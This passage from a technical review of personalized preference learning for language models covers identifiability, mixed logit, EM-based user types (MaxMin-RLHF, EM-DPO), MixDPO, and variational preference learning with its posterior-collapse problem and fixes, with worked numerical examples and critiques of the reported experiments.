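For general sets, however, the researchers' guarantee requires a number of moments proportional to Bm/ε. With ten features, B = 1 and an error of 0.1, that is on the order of 200 moments, far too many to estimate. A developer would have to rely on the first few and hope they capture what matters.

### How realistic the assumptions are

The method assumes that each user's reward is linear in the features, as ordinary reward models usually do. If length is a single feature, the reward rises or falls steadily with length, so the model can't represent a user who likes medium-length summaries best. Adding the square of length as another feature fixes this, but more features require more users and make it harder to ask every question.

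The researcher needs to ask questions in every direction. If lengths run from 0 to 1, the difference between two squared lengths equals the difference in length times the sum of the lengths, which is at most 2. So no two summaries differ only in squared length, and the researcher can't ask about that direction. Directions don't have to be equally common, since a researcher can give more weight to answers about rare ones, as Gautier and Kitamura do, but weighting can't make up for a direction that never occurs.

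Existing datasets are a poor substitute for questions chosen in this way. In *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries*, Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik (2024) studied the easier task of learning one linear reward function shared by everybody. They proved that for many ways of generating pairs, no method can learn the weights efficiently unless it chooses the pairs itself, even if the answers contain no mistakes. When the answers contain no mistakes, passively collected pairs are still enough to predict choices on similar pairs, so a reward model may predict well and have the wrong weights.

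*Equal lengths.* Without noise, doubling all of a user's weights changes none of their answers. Gautier and Kitamura therefore treat giving every weight vector a length of 1 as a harmless convention, which it is for describing choices. When comparing people, however, it determines how much each person counts, in a way that depends on the units of the embedding. Suppose the embedding measured length in units half as large. The two camps would still be (1, 0) and (0, 1) and would give the same answers, but the length camp's rewards would double. On the pair where a was longer and gentler, the average gap would change from −0.05 to 0.25, so a would now rank first.

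Ge, Halpern and colleagues extend their results from answers without mistakes to noisy answers, including answers that follow the Bradley–Terry model. The probability of picking one response over the other may be any known function of the reward gap, as long as it is the same function for everyone and treats the two responses symmetrically. The averages still point in the right directions, and only the constants change.

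Noise makes these constants much smaller, however. In two dimensions, with q of length 1 and the standard Bradley–Terry formula, c₂ falls from 0.318 to 0.118, so estimating the average user takes about seven times as many users. The constant for cos 3t falls from 0.106 to 0.0023, so estimating that component takes roughly 2,000 times as many. The loss is larger for cos 3t because fine detail comes from the sharp boundary between a user's yes and no answers, which noise blurs.

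With many features, a random question is nearly at right angles to any user's weights, so the reward gap is tiny and the number of users needed to estimate the average grows with m² instead of m. For 4,096 features and an error of 0.1, that means about 13 billion users instead of 1.3 million. Fewer features, pairs of responses that differ more, or users who answer more consistently would reduce this number.

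Two comparisons per user at least provide a check on noise. Each user's squared weights add up to 1, so the averages of those squared weights in the second moment must also add up to 1. If a researcher uses the constant for noise-free answers and gets a sum of 0.2, people are answering inconsistently. The sum would be 0 if everyone answered at random.

### Why the impossibility theorem does not apply

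The impossibility proof by Shirali and colleagues relies on a few users with enormous rewards and a majority who are indifferent. Requiring every user's weight vector to have unit length rules out both, since no vector can be longer than another or equal to zero.

Limiting the size of rewards is not enough alone to determine the average reward, because populations with the same vote share on a pair can have different averages. If rewards on different pairs can be unrelated, questions about other pairs don't help distinguish these populations. In the linear model, a user who cares little about one direction must care more about another, and their answers about that other direction reveal this.

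Linearity without unit length isn't enough either. If the bluntness camp cared twice as much as the length camp, the average user would be (0.6, 0.8) instead of (0.6, 0.4), but every noise-free answer would be the same, however many questions each person answered. The response-time method of Echenique and colleagues doesn't need the reward vectors to have equal length. They also note that the worst-case loss of average reward that Gölz and colleagues proved for choice data can occur with linear rewards.

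Aiyer and Shao drop both assumptions. They require only that rewards are bounded and that choices follow the Bradley–Terry model with a known reliability, so a user's answer on one pair gives no information about another. The only way to learn how strongly a user feels about a pair is to ask about it repeatedly. If a user picks a with probability p, d answers per user reveal the population averages of p, p², and so on up to p^d. The reward gap is proportional to log(p/(1 − p)), which no finite combination of these powers matches exactly, so the required number of repeats grows as average rewards get closer.

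Most users need not answer many extra questions. One of Aiyer and Shao's methods picks the number of repeats at random for each user and gives more weight to later answers, which fewer users supply. In their simulations, it used between 1 and 2.24 comparisons per user on average, although a few users had to answer many more.

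## Mixture models: user types and mixed logit

Two comparisons per user can in principle reveal a distribution of any shape, but recovering its fine detail may require more users than exist. Economists have long avoided this problem by assuming a shape, such as a bell curve or a handful of user types, and estimating only the few numbers that describe it. This takes far less data, but some features of the fitted distribution may come from the assumption rather than the data.

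### Mixed logit

Economists call their model *mixed logit*. Each user again has a list of weights θ and gives response a the reward θ · x(a). Users follow the Bradley–Terry model, and f(θ) describes how common each list of weights is. If q = x(a) − x(b), the share of votes for a is

P(a beats b) = ∫ σ(θ · q) f(θ) dθ.

A researcher chooses a family of distributions for f and adjusts its parameters until the predicted votes fit the data. The integral rarely has an exact solution, so software usually averages σ(θ · q) over random draws of θ. *MixDPO* (Imai, Heydari and colleagues, 2026) says researchers often use normal distributions, which allow a weight to be positive for some people and negative for others, or log-normal ones, which give everyone's weight the same sign. It also cites a proof by McFadden and Train (2000) that mixed logit can approximate any model in which people choose the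 option with the highest utility and utilities vary randomly. The proof doesn't guarantee that the family a researcher chooses will fit.

Suppose length is the only feature and users' weights on it are normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation s. When two responses differ only slightly in length, the vote share depends almost entirely on μ. When they differ greatly, the longer one's share approaches the fraction of users who prefer longer responses, Φ(μ/s). Anonymous votes can therefore determine both parameters, unless μ is 0, in which case the votes on every pair split 50–50 regardless of s.

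But we can't tell from the votes alone that the distribution is a bell curve. If μ and s are both 1, then under the model 84% of users prefer longer responses and 16% prefer shorter ones. A population in which 68% prefer longer responses, 32% don't care and nobody prefers shorter ones can produce exactly the same vote share on every pair. The 16% who seem to prefer shorter responses may appear only because we assumed a bell curve, which always has a left tail.

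Repeated choices help to test the assumed shape. If one user labels d pairs, the probability of those labels is

∫ [σ(±θ · q₁) × … × σ(±θ · q_d)] f(θ) dθ,

with a plus sign for each pair on which the user picked the first response. The product is inside the integral because the same θ produced all the labels. Suppose users twice compare a very long response with a very short one. About 16% of the first population choose the short one both times, compared with 8% of the second.

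With enough labels from each user, no assumption about f is necessary. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, point out that θ · q equals log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the user's probability of choosing a. If we know p for as many independent directions q as there are features, we can solve for θ. A model with 4,096 features would need at least 4,096 pairs from each user, and in practice many more, because a single label isn't enough to estimate p.

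### One choice among three responses

Chidambaram and colleagues also consider a different question, in which each user sees three responses and picks a favourite. Under the usual extension of the Bradley–Terry model, the chance of picking a is

e^(θ · x(a)) / [e^(θ · x(a)) + e^(θ · x(b)) + e^(θ · x(c))].

They first show that one binary comparison per user doesn't identify f, using the same pairs of opposite users, θ and −θ, as in the previous section. They then apply a theorem that Fox, Kim and colleagues (2012) proved in *The random coefficients logit model is identified*. One favourite per user is enough to identify f, without a full ranking, if four conditions hold:

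- Every choice includes at least three responses.
- The features of the responses can vary freely within some region around zero.
- Users' weights are independent of which responses they see.
- Very large weights are rare enough. Formally, if m_l is the average of the lth power of the length of θ, every m_l must be finite and the sum of m_l^(−1/l) over all l must be infinite.

Normal, uniform and exponential distributions meet the last condition, known as the Carleman condition, and so does any finite set of types. The log-normal distribution is a popular choice but doesn't meet the condition, so the theorem doesn't cover it.

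To see why the third response helps, suppose b and c have identical features, so a user's reward gap between a and b equals the gap between a and c.

| Users' reward gaps | Choose a over b | Choose a from a, b and c |
|---|---|---|
| All 0 | 50% | 33.3% |
| Half 2, half −2 | 50% | 42.5% |
| Half 4, half −4 | 50% | 48.7% |

With a gap of g, the chance of choosing a from all three is σ(g − log 2). This curve isn't symmetric around a gap of 0, so users with opposite preferences no longer cancel out. However, the example relies on the model's assumption that each response gets its own random noise. Users who see b and c as paraphrases of one answer might treat them as a single option, and a would then get 50% in every row. With three distinct responses, the benefit doesn't depend entirely on noise, because a is the favourite for fewer than half of the directions of θ.

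The assumptions differ from those of Ge and colleagues, who need two comparisons per user:

| | Two comparisons | One favourite out of three |
|---|---|---|
| Length of users' weights | 1 for everyone | Any, subject to the Carleman condition |
| Noise | None, or a known symmetric form | Logistic, equally strong for everyone |
| Questions | Every direction | A small region around zero |

The abstract of Chidambaram and colleagues' paper says that binary comparisons are insufficient with finite data per user, and its subtitle refers to "the necessity of ternary preferences". Their proof covers only one comparison per user. Under the same conditions, two binary comparisons are enough as well. Close to a tie,

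σ(z) − ½ = z/4 − z³/48 + …,

which contains only odd powers of z, so one answer per user reveals only the odd moments of θ. As in the proof by Ge and colleagues, a second answer supplies the even ones. Together, the moments determine f if the Carleman condition holds.

Both arguments depend on exactly how vote shares curve when users are almost indifferent, and measuring that would take a huge amount of data. We also can't infer from identification how many users are enough.

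### Finding types with expectation–maximisation

A simpler assumption is that there are K types of user, with reward functions r₁, …, r_K and shares w₁, …, w_K. If the researcher lists the possible types in advance, only the shares are unknown. Bajari, Fox and Ryan (2007), in *Linear Regression Estimation of Discrete Choice Models*, observe that vote shares are then a linear function of the unknowns, so constrained linear regression can estimate them. A long enough list can approximate any distribution, but listing ten possible weights for each of ten features already gives ten billion types.

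Methods for language models therefore usually learn the types as well, with an algorithm called expectation–maximisation (EM):

1. Guess each type's reward function and share.
2. For each user u, calculate the probability γ_uk of belonging to type k. This is the E-step. If P_k(y) is the probability that type k gives label y, then γ_uk = w_k Π_j P_k(y_uj) / Σ_l w_l Π_j P_l(y_uj), where j runs over the user's labels.
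3. Set each w_k to the average of γ_uk over users, and refit each r_k to everybody's labels, giving user u's labels a weight of γ_uk. This is the M-step.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the results stop changing.

Suppose two equally common types of user choose a long response over a short one with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. A user who chooses "long" once has an 80% chance of belonging to the first type. Each further "long" multiplies the odds by 4, so three in a row give odds of 64 to 1, or a probability of 98.5%. Two "long" labels and one "short" bring the probability back to 80%.

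The algorithm has to estimate the 0.8 and 0.2 from the labels. With three labels per user, about 26% of users choose "long" every time, 24% twice, 24% once and 26% never. If the initial guesses are 0.6 and 0.4, the estimate for the first type rises to 0.66 after one round, then to 0.72, 0.77 and 0.79, before settling at 0.8. The estimate for the second type falls to 0.2 in the same way.

With one label per user, half the users choose "long" and the estimates stay at 0.6 and 0.4, as would any other pair of initial guesses that add up to 1. The algorithm still returns two types, but the difference between them comes entirely from the initial guess. When everyone answers this one question and the types' shares are unknown, three labels per user are enough but two are not, because two labels give only two independent facts about three unknowns.

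Each round of EM raises the likelihood of the data or leaves it unchanged. *Dynamic Programming for Instance Annotation in Multi-instance Multi-label Learning* (2014) notes that this remains true if the M-step only improves the fit instead of finding the best one. This matters for neural networks because their training rarely finds the best fit. But EM can stop at a poor solution. For example, if all the types start out identical, every user is equally likely to belong to each of them, and the types never separate.

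### MaxMin-RLHF

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) was one of the first applications to language models. Its E-step assigns each user entirely to the most likely type. This is simpler than keeping probabilities, but it exaggerates the differences between types. In the example with three labels per user, it would estimate probabilities of 0.84 and 0.16 instead of 0.8 and 0.2. If every user chose at random, it would still find two types, one choosing "long" 75% of the time and the other 25%. Ordinary EM would slowly bring both estimates back to 50%.

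Chakraborty and colleagues used GPT-4 to simulate annotators with different preferences. In each of three experiments, they fitted two reward models to 60 training users, 30 from each of two groups, and EM had sorted every user correctly after four rounds. They also showed what happens when a single reward model has to serve groups of unequal size:

| Ratio of majority to minority | Majority accuracy | Minority accuracy |
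|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

At 2:1, the model was already no better than guessing for the minority.

To train one chatbot for both groups, the method repeatedly finds the group with the lowest average reward and updates the chatbot to raise that reward. GPT-4 then compared the chatbot's answers to 50 prompts with those of the original language model, Tulu2-7B. Judged by the preferences of the group that formed the minority in the unequal mixtures, the new chatbot won 60.0%, 56.0% and 55.6% of comparisons in the three experiments. A chatbot trained on a single reward model from a 10:1 mixture won 45.1%, 46.0% and 45.0%.

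This comparison overstates the benefit of the method, because the researchers describe fitting the two types only to evenly divided users. Single reward models trained on even mixtures had win rates of 52.0%, 54.0% and 52.6%, and the method improved on these by between 2 and 8 percentage points. With 50 prompts, each win rate has a standard error of about 7 points. The experiments also don't show whether EM could find a group making up only a tenth of the users.

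Without the common zero discussed in the first section, which group seems worst off can also depend on arbitrary constants in the fitted rewards.

### EM-DPO

Chidambaram and colleagues combine EM with direct preference optimization. Each type has its own language model π_k, and DPO's implicit reward, κ log(π_k(a)/π_ref(a)), gives the probabilities for the E-step. The M-step trains each π_k on all the labels, weighted by γ_uk. The only user information the method requires is which labels came from the same person. Language models that started out identical would stay identical, so the researchers first cluster users by the text of the responses they chose.

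In an earlier paper with the same main title, Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2024) tested the method on 200 simulated annotators who each labelled ten pairs. There were three possible responses, and each of the three types of annotator strongly preferred a different one. The types made up 53.5%, 33.5% and 13% of the annotators, and EM recovered these shares exactly. This was an easy case because the types had different favourites and made almost no mistakes.

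The 2025 experiments used a real language model, Mistral 7B, but the users were again simulated. One experiment used opinion polls from Britain, Indonesia, Mexico and Pakistan. Each of 1,500 training users answered 32 questions, and every answer was drawn at random from the poll results for that user's country. The researchers paired each answer with a randomly chosen alternative. For each country, they reported results for the fitted model that suited it best.

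| | Britain | Indonesia | Mexico | Pakistan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One DPO model | 68.1% | 73.2% | 75.4% | 75.4% |
| EM-DPO | 71.0% | 71.5% | 74.7% | 76.7% |
| One model per country, countries known | 70.3% | 74.0% | 73.8% | 77.9% |

These are the percentages of pairs that each model ranked correctly. The average is 73.5% for EM-DPO and 73.0% for a single model, and knowing the countries raises it only to 74.0%. The researchers emphasize a different measure, the average gap between the implicit rewards of the chosen and rejected answers, which EM-DPO increased by 29% to 39%. But a model can widen this gap by becoming more confident, without ranking any more pairs correctly. The simulation also suits the method unusually well, because two simulated people from the same country differ only by chance, while real Mexicans, for example, disagree with one another consistently.

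Another experiment tested whether a choice among three options is better than a choice between two. The options were short personality descriptions, such as "act wild and crazy". Simulated users came from three types, and the second type's preferences were opposite to the first's. Each user gave only one label.

| | Type 1 (30%) | Type 2 (30%) | Type 3 (40%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One DPO model | 53.2% | 51.2% | 66.6% |
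| EM-DPO, two options | 51.5% | 55.0% | 65.1% |
| EM-DPO, three options | 58.4% | 58.4% | 63.4% |
| One model per type, types known, more data | 76.0% | 77.3% | 71.0% |

With two options, EM-DPO did no better overall than a single model. With three, it did better for the two opposite types and slightly worse for the third. This agrees with the theorem, but choosing among three options also gives more information per label, whether or not there are hidden types. The gap between the last two rows is much larger than the gain from the third option, so one label per user wasn't enough in practice, even though it is enough for identifiability.

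When a developer needs a single chatbot, Chidambaram and colleagues minimize the largest *regret* of any group. A group's regret is the reward it would get from its own model minus the reward it gets from the shared one. Adding a constant to all of a group's rewards doesn't change its regret, so the groups' rewards don't need a common zero. In the summary-length example, the largest regret is 4 for short or long summaries and 3 for medium ones, and these values stay the same if we subtract 4 from all of type B's rewards.

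Regret also accounts for how much a group stands to lose. In an example from the 2024 paper, one user gives three responses rewards of 0, 0.01 and 0.02, and another gives them 0, 10 and 1. Maximizing the lowest reward selects the third response, which gives the first user 0.01 more than the second response would, but gives the second user 9 less. Minimizing the largest regret selects the second response. The comparison still assumes that a point of reward means the same for both users.

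In the language model experiments, this approach reduced the largest regret from 3.18 to 1.73 on the poll data and from 4.14 to 3.44 on the personality data, compared with a single DPO model. But this regret is relative to the models that EM-DPO fitted. If those models represent the wrong types, low regret doesn't show that real groups are well served.

### MixDPO

Imai and colleagues use mixed logit in a more limited way. In their method, MixDPO, everyone shares one reward function, r(a) = log(π(a)/π_ref(a)), and only the strength of preference varies. They replace DPO's fixed κ with a random positive number β and minimize

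−log E_β[σ(β(r(winner) − r(loser)))].

The researchers describe β as each person's sensitivity to differences in reward, but the loss averages over β separately for every label and doesn't use user IDs, so the model can't learn whether the same people are consistently sensitive. Since β is always positive, every user in the model is more likely to choose the response with the higher shared reward. The model can therefore represent users who differ in how much they care about length, but not users who disagree about whether summaries should be long or short.

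MixDPO learns the distribution of β during training, modeling it as either log-normal or gamma. Imai and colleagues tested it with two small language models, Pythia-2.8B and Llama-3.2-1B, on three datasets of human preferences. The table shows how often GPT-4-Turbo preferred each trained model's answers to those of the same model before preference training.

| Dataset | Model | DPO | MixDPO, log-normal | MixDPO, gamma |
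|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | Pythia | 51.1% | 59.6% | 62.3% |
| PRISM | Llama | 65.0% | 67.6% | 67.9% |
| Community Alignment | Pythia | 35.9% | 41.2% | 47.6% |
| Community Alignment | Llama | 70.7% | 70.8% | 67.5% |
| Anthropic-HH | Pythia | 69.3% | 71.7% | 58.2% |
| Anthropic-HH | Llama | 71.6% | 73.8% | 54.9% |

The log-normal version did at least as well as DPO every time, but its improvement was statistically significant only in the first result. The gamma version was significantly better twice and significantly worse twice, both times on Anthropic-HH. On PRISM, both versions widened the average gap in log probability between the responses people chose and those they rejected, across groups defined by age, education and other characteristics.

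These gains may not come from modeling differences in strength of preference. The DPO baseline used a fixed κ of 0.1, while MixDPO could adjust both the average and the spread of β, so some of the improvement may come from a better average. Averaging over β also makes training less sensitive to labels that contradict the model. If the model scores the winner 6 points below the loser, the slope of the loss is about 1 when β is always 1. When β is equally likely to be 0.1 or 1.9, the slope is about 0.06, so the label has much less influence. This helps when the label is a mistake, but the label might instead come from someone with a minority preference.

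Imai and colleagues also propose using the variance of β to measure how much preferences vary within a dataset. The variance fell quickly on Anthropic-HH and stayed higher on the other two datasets. But it can be low even when people want different things. If half of users want long summaries and half want short ones, the model can fit their votes with a shared reward gap of 0, whatever the variance of β. The variance also depends on the arbitrary scale of the rewards, and falls to a quarter if that scale doubles. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) finds that, in a related method, differences in response length can affect the fitted scale even when strength of preference stays the same.

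### Too many types, or too few

The developer has to choose K, the number of user types. Chidambaram and colleagues compared several values on validation data from each of their simulated groups. Accuracy showed no trend as K changed, and the gap in implicit rewards improved little beyond four types. They therefore used four types in both experiments, although the personality data had only three. With real users, a developer wouldn't know the true groups and could at best check how well each K predicts further labels from the same people.

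The number of types needed can also grow quickly. If users differ on ten independent yes-or-no questions of taste, describing every combination takes 1,024 types. EM-DPO trains a separate language model for each type, so memory use grows in proportion to K. Sharing some parameters between the models would reduce memory use.

It is hard to identify the users in a small group and to learn their preferences. Suppose 1% of users belong to a type that chooses "long" 80% of the time, and the rest belong to a type that chooses it 20% of the time. After three "long" labels in a row, the probability that a user belongs to the rare type is only 39%, compared with 98.5% when the types are equally common. If 1% of the 1,500 users in the poll experiment had formed a separate type, that type would have had 15 users and a total of 480 labels for training a language model.

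The results can also depend on where EM starts. Chidambaram and colleagues acknowledge that it may get stuck in a local optimum, and suggest using demographic data or a language model's judgments to choose a better initial guess. Running EM from several starting points and comparing the resulting groups would at least show whether the types are stable.

Some users may not belong to any of the types. The probabilities γ_uk always add up to 1, so EM can assign a user to one type with high probability even when no type describes them. For example, suppose a user with no preference about length labels 20 pairs, and the only available types choose "long" 80% or 20% of the time. About half the time, the user will choose one length at least 12 times, and EM will then give one type a probability of at least 99.6%. More labels tend to push that probability higher. A developer can catch some of these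 cases by checking how probable a user's labels are under the best-fitting type. A user who chose "long" 80% of the time, for instance, would choose it in 12 or fewer of 20 comparisons only about 3% of the time. A method called PAL is more flexible and treats each user as a blend of shared prototypes.

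## Variational preference learning: inferring a user's reward from a handful of pairs

A mixture model sorts people into a fixed number of types. Variational preference learning (VPL) replaces the type with a list of numbers that can vary continuously, and trains a neural network to infer those numbers from a few of a user's labels. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method, and many later papers use it as a baseline. VPL needs several labels known to come from the same person, usually two to sixteen, but it doesn't need demographic data or a preset number of types.

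### From labelled pairs to a personal reward

The list of numbers, z, is a latent variable. In the version for language models it has 512 or 1,024 entries, and the method works as follows:

1. A language model turns each response, together with its prompt, into an embedding.
2. For each pair the user has labelled, a small network combines the embeddings of the chosen and rejected responses into one vector.
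3. A self-attention layer merges these vectors and outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation s for every entry of z. Together they define a normal distribution q(z | D), where D is the user's set of labelled pairs.
4. The model draws z from this distribution.
5. A reward network takes z and the embedding of a new response a, and outputs the reward r(a, z).

Steps 2 and 3 make up the *encoder*. All users share the same networks, so the encoder can produce a distribution for a new user from a few labeled pairs, without retraining. Some implementations, such as the one in *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025), set the variance to zero and use only the mean.

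This design assumes that a single z explains all of a person's choices. If someone wants long answers about history and short ones about cooking, z has to represent both tastes, and the labelled pairs have to reveal both.

### The training objective

Training maximizes the following quantity, averaged over users and their labels:

E_{z∼q(z|D)}[log σ(r(winner, z) − r(loser, z))] − β KL(q(z | D) ‖ p(z)).

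The expectation is the usual Bradley–Terry log-likelihood, except that the rewards depend on z. Maximizing it trains the encoder to put useful information into z, because the reward network has no other access to the user's labels. For large datasets, Poddar and colleagues found it essential to reuse each training pair four or eight times, each time giving the encoder a different sample of the same user's labels.

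The KL term penalizes the difference between the user's distribution and a *prior* p(z), normally a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 for every entry. Each entry adds

½(μ² + s² − 1 − log s²),

which is zero only if μ is 0 and s is 1. Without this penalty, the encoder could give every training user an arbitrary, very precise code, and values of z between those codes might mean nothing. When β is 1, the whole objective is a lower bound on the log-probability of the labels.

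The penalty in effect makes it worthwhile to encode information about a user in z only if that raises the log-likelihood of the user's labels by more than it raises the penalty. Take the previous section's two equally common types, who choose long summaries with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. Suppose the encoder gives them means of 1 and −1 on one entry of z, with a standard deviation of 0.5. If β is 1, this adds a penalty of 0.82 per user. Knowing z raises the average log-likelihood of a label by a little under 0.2, so the total gain exceeds the penalty only for users with at least five labels.

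If the objective counts only one label for each penalty, as in the formula above, then at β = 1 no code improves the average prediction by more than its average penalty. This is because z can't contain more information about one label than it contains about the user, and the average penalty is at least as large as the information about the user. In practice, β is usually far below 1. Poddar and colleagues set it to 0.0001 for one of their language datasets and to 0 for the other. In simulated control tasks, they repeatedly varied it between 0 and 1 during training.

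### How z describes a population

Drawing z from the prior and passing it to the reward network produces a random reward function, so the prior and the network together define a distribution over reward functions. The prior is Gaussian, but the network can transform it into distributions of other shapes. If z were a single number and 10% of users wanted short summaries, the network could assign higher reward to short summaries when z is below −1.28.

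The Gaussian q(z | D) is a bigger restriction. It has only one peak, so it can't easily represent a belief that a user is one of two very different types rather than somewhere in between.

The width of q(z | D) reflects uncertainty about one user and should shrink as that user labels more pairs. Disagreement in the population appears as differences between the means of users' distributions. The prior describes the population correctly only if these distributions, combined, resemble it. When β is 0, training does not ensure this, and a z drawn from the prior may give a reward function that nobody has. The encodings of the training users are then a better guide to which preferences exist. Poddar and colleagues do not prove that either sampling from the prior or using these encodings recovers the true distribution.

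### Putting users' rewards on one scale

Poddar and colleagues found that the learned rewards had vastly different scales for different values of z. This is a problem for anyone who wants to train one policy (a system that chooses actions or responses) to serve every user, because the largest rewards can dominate the training. They therefore replace each reward with the average probability of beating an option c from a comparison set:

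r̃(a, z) = average over c of σ(r(a, z) − r(c, z)).

The new score lies between 0 and 1 and doesn't change if all of a user's rewards rise by the same amount. In the summary-length example, type A's rewards of 0, 1 and 4 for short, medium and long summaries become 0.26, 0.43 and 0.81 if the three lengths form the comparison set. In a simulated maze, the new score worked better than dividing by the largest reward. Dividing by the average reward for each z failed badly.

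Rescaling preserves each user's ranking but discards most of the information about how strongly they feel. The rescaled rewards are useful for training a personalised policy, but averaging them over users gives each response's Borda count, so we can't use them to find the response with the highest average reward.

### Tests with simulated users

Poddar and colleagues simulated all their users. In the control tasks, a point moved through a maze to one of two or ten preferred destinations, a robot arm put a box in one of two places, and a mobile robot delivered a bowl according to each user's ranking of five places. In a fourth task, a robot tidied a kitchen, grouping items by material or by function. Policies trained with VPL satisfied users more often than those trained with a single reward function or distributional preference learning (DPL). VPL kept its advantage when the number of simulated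 users in the bowl task rose from 5 to 100.

In the tidying task, accuracy improved as the robot asked more questions. Some questions concerned objects that both types of user would put in the same place, so the answers didn't help tell the types apart. If two types disagree on 30% of pairs, the chance that a random sample includes no disputed pair is 49% with two pairs and 6% with eight.

A developer can choose better questions by looking for the set whose answers would reveal the most about z. To find this set, Poddar and colleagues sample many sets of questions and run the encoder on every possible combination of answers to each set, up to 256 for eight questions. Questions chosen this way matched the performance of random questions while using half as many labels.

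They tested language models on two datasets. In *Pets*, both types of user like birds best and rabbits least, but one prefers dogs to cats and the other cats to dogs. The encoder received one to four labels, all comparing dogs with cats. In *UltraFeedback-P*, each type of user judges responses by one attribute, such as helpfulness or honesty, as scored by GPT-4. The encoder received eight labels when there were two types of user and between two and eight when there were four. The table shows the percentage of choices each reward model predicted correctly.

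| | Pets, disputed pairs | Pets, all pairs | Two types, GPT-2 | Two types, Llama 2 | Four types, GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single reward function | 63.3% | 94.9% | 49.8% | 47.2% | 53.5% |
| DPL | 70.6% | 95.0% | 49.6% | 49.5% | 52.9% |
| VPL | 100% | 100% | 74.8% | 76.4% | 61.5% |

The results for Pets also come from GPT-2. The test conditions strongly favoured VPL. For the two-type test, Poddar and colleagues removed every pair on which the types agreed, so a single reward function could do no better than chance. This also made every label in the encoder's input informative about the user's type. Those labels came from a fixed survey of 100 pairs for GPT-2 and 16 for Llama 2, so the encoder could have memorized which answers went with which type. With four types, some survey pairs didn't separate every type from the others, and VPL's gain over a single reward function fell from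 25 percentage points to 8.

VPL still beat the other methods when the researchers flipped 25% of the labels given to the encoder at test time. Longer inputs made it more robust, as one would expect with two opposed types of user. If each label points to the right type 75% of the time, a majority vote identifies the user's type 75% of the time with two labels (breaking ties at random) and 93% with eight. With half of the labels flipped, the input contained no information about the user, and VPL performed like a single reward function. It also performed like a single reward function, at about 77%, when every user had the same preferences. In the language experiments, the researchers tested only reward models and didn't train a chatbot.

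### When the reward model ignores z

A VPL model can learn to give the same rewards whatever z is, which leaves it with a single reward function. This is called *posterior collapse*, and it was already known in other models with this kind of encoder. *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kim and Kim, 2026) was the first paper to report it in preference learning.

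They suggest two causes. First, people's preferences between long texts are hard to compress, so early in training z is mostly noise and the reward network learns to ignore it. Second, the network can predict many labels from the text of the responses alone. Once the rewards no longer depend on z, the likelihood gives the encoder no training signal, and only the KL penalty affects it, pulling every user's mean towards 0 and standard deviation towards 1.

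Kim and Kim detect collapse by measuring the share of *active units*, the entries in z whose mean varies noticeably between users. They tested VPL and their own method, swap-guided preference learning (SPL), on larger versions of the UltraFeedback-P datasets with up to eight labels per simulated user.

| | Two types, 3B model | Two types, 8B model | Four types, 3B model | Four types, 8B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
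| Single reward function, accuracy | 62.3% | 62.6% | 57.1% | 57.4% |
| VPL, accuracy | 62.4% | 62.7% | 57.0% | 57.1% |
| VPL, active units | 88% | 91% | 0% | 0% |
| SPL, accuracy | 63.3% | 63.7% | 61.6% | 62.2% |
| SPL, active units | 93% | 97% | 82% | 96% |

With four types, VPL collapsed completely. With two, most of z was active, but VPL still predicted choices no better than a single reward function did, so an encoder can distinguish users without helping to predict what they want.

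These results look very different from the 25-point gain that Poddar and colleagues reported for two types, probably mainly because of the data. The single reward function scored 62%, which means the types agreed on many pairs here. Agreement leaves less for z to explain and makes the encoder's input less informative.

Not all of Kim and Kim's results fit the explanation that collapse happens because the KL penalty outweighs the evidence from a few labels. With two types, VPL had no active units at the smallest penalty they tried (β = 3 × 10⁻⁷) and about 90% at a penalty ten times larger. With four types, VPL's active units rose from 0% to 31% when they cut the input to between two and four labels, although its accuracy stayed at 56.9%. Having few labels clearly makes users harder to identify, but it didn't make collapse more likely in these tests.

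### Attempts to prevent collapse

Kim and Kim based their remedy on an experiment in which they reversed all of a user's labels, creating an imaginary user with opposite preferences. When VPL was working, the reversal changed the sign of μ and left s alone. When it had collapsed, the reversal changed neither. SPL makes three additions to VPL:

- An extra loss encourages the encoder to give opposite means, and similar variances, to a user and their imaginary opposite.
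- A *normalizing flow*, a series of invertible transformations, turns the encoder's Gaussian into a distribution that can have several peaks. Each step shifts z using the information that changes when the labels are reversed, and stretches z using the information that stays the same.
- The reward network uses z to scale and shift the embedding of each response, which lets the influence of z vary between users.

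Of SPL's three parts, the flow seems to matter most. On the 8B model with four types, the extra loss alone left accuracy at 57.2% with no active units, and the flow alone reached 59.1%. Adding either of the other two parts to the flow brought accuracy to about 62%. SPL still scored 61.4% on the 3B model when Kim and Kim flipped 25% of the labels. But with two to four labels per user it scored 58.1%, only 1.2 points above a single reward function.

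If the mirror idea held exactly, so that changing the sign of z always reversed a user's preferences, a Gaussian prior would make every reward function as common as its opposite, and the model would predict a 50–50 vote on every pair. SPL doesn't impose this symmetry on the reward network, so the trained model can still represent preferences that everyone shares.

In *Federated Variational Preference Alignment with Gumbel-Softmax Prior for Personalized User Preferences*, Koo, Kim and colleagues (2026) study collapse when labels never leave each user's device. They argue that the KL penalty dominates in this setting because each device has little data and cannot see other users' data. Their method replaces the standard Gaussian prior with a weighted mixture of other devices' distributions. It also pulls each device's z towards one of two well-separated points.

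In one test, they trained on ten simulated devices and evaluated on those and ten new ones. Half of each group had only helpfulness labels from HH-RLHF and half had only harmlessness labels. GPT-4o compared the resulting chatbot's answers with those of a fixed baseline model:

| | Helpfulness, seen | Helpfulness, unseen | Harmlessness, seen | Harmlessness, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single reward function (FedBiscuit) | 47.3% | 47.6% | 79.3% | 78.4% |
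| VPL on separate devices | 56.2% | 49.3% | 83.8% | 75.2% |
| Koo and colleagues' method | 65.3% | 63.2% | 94.3% | 91.2% |

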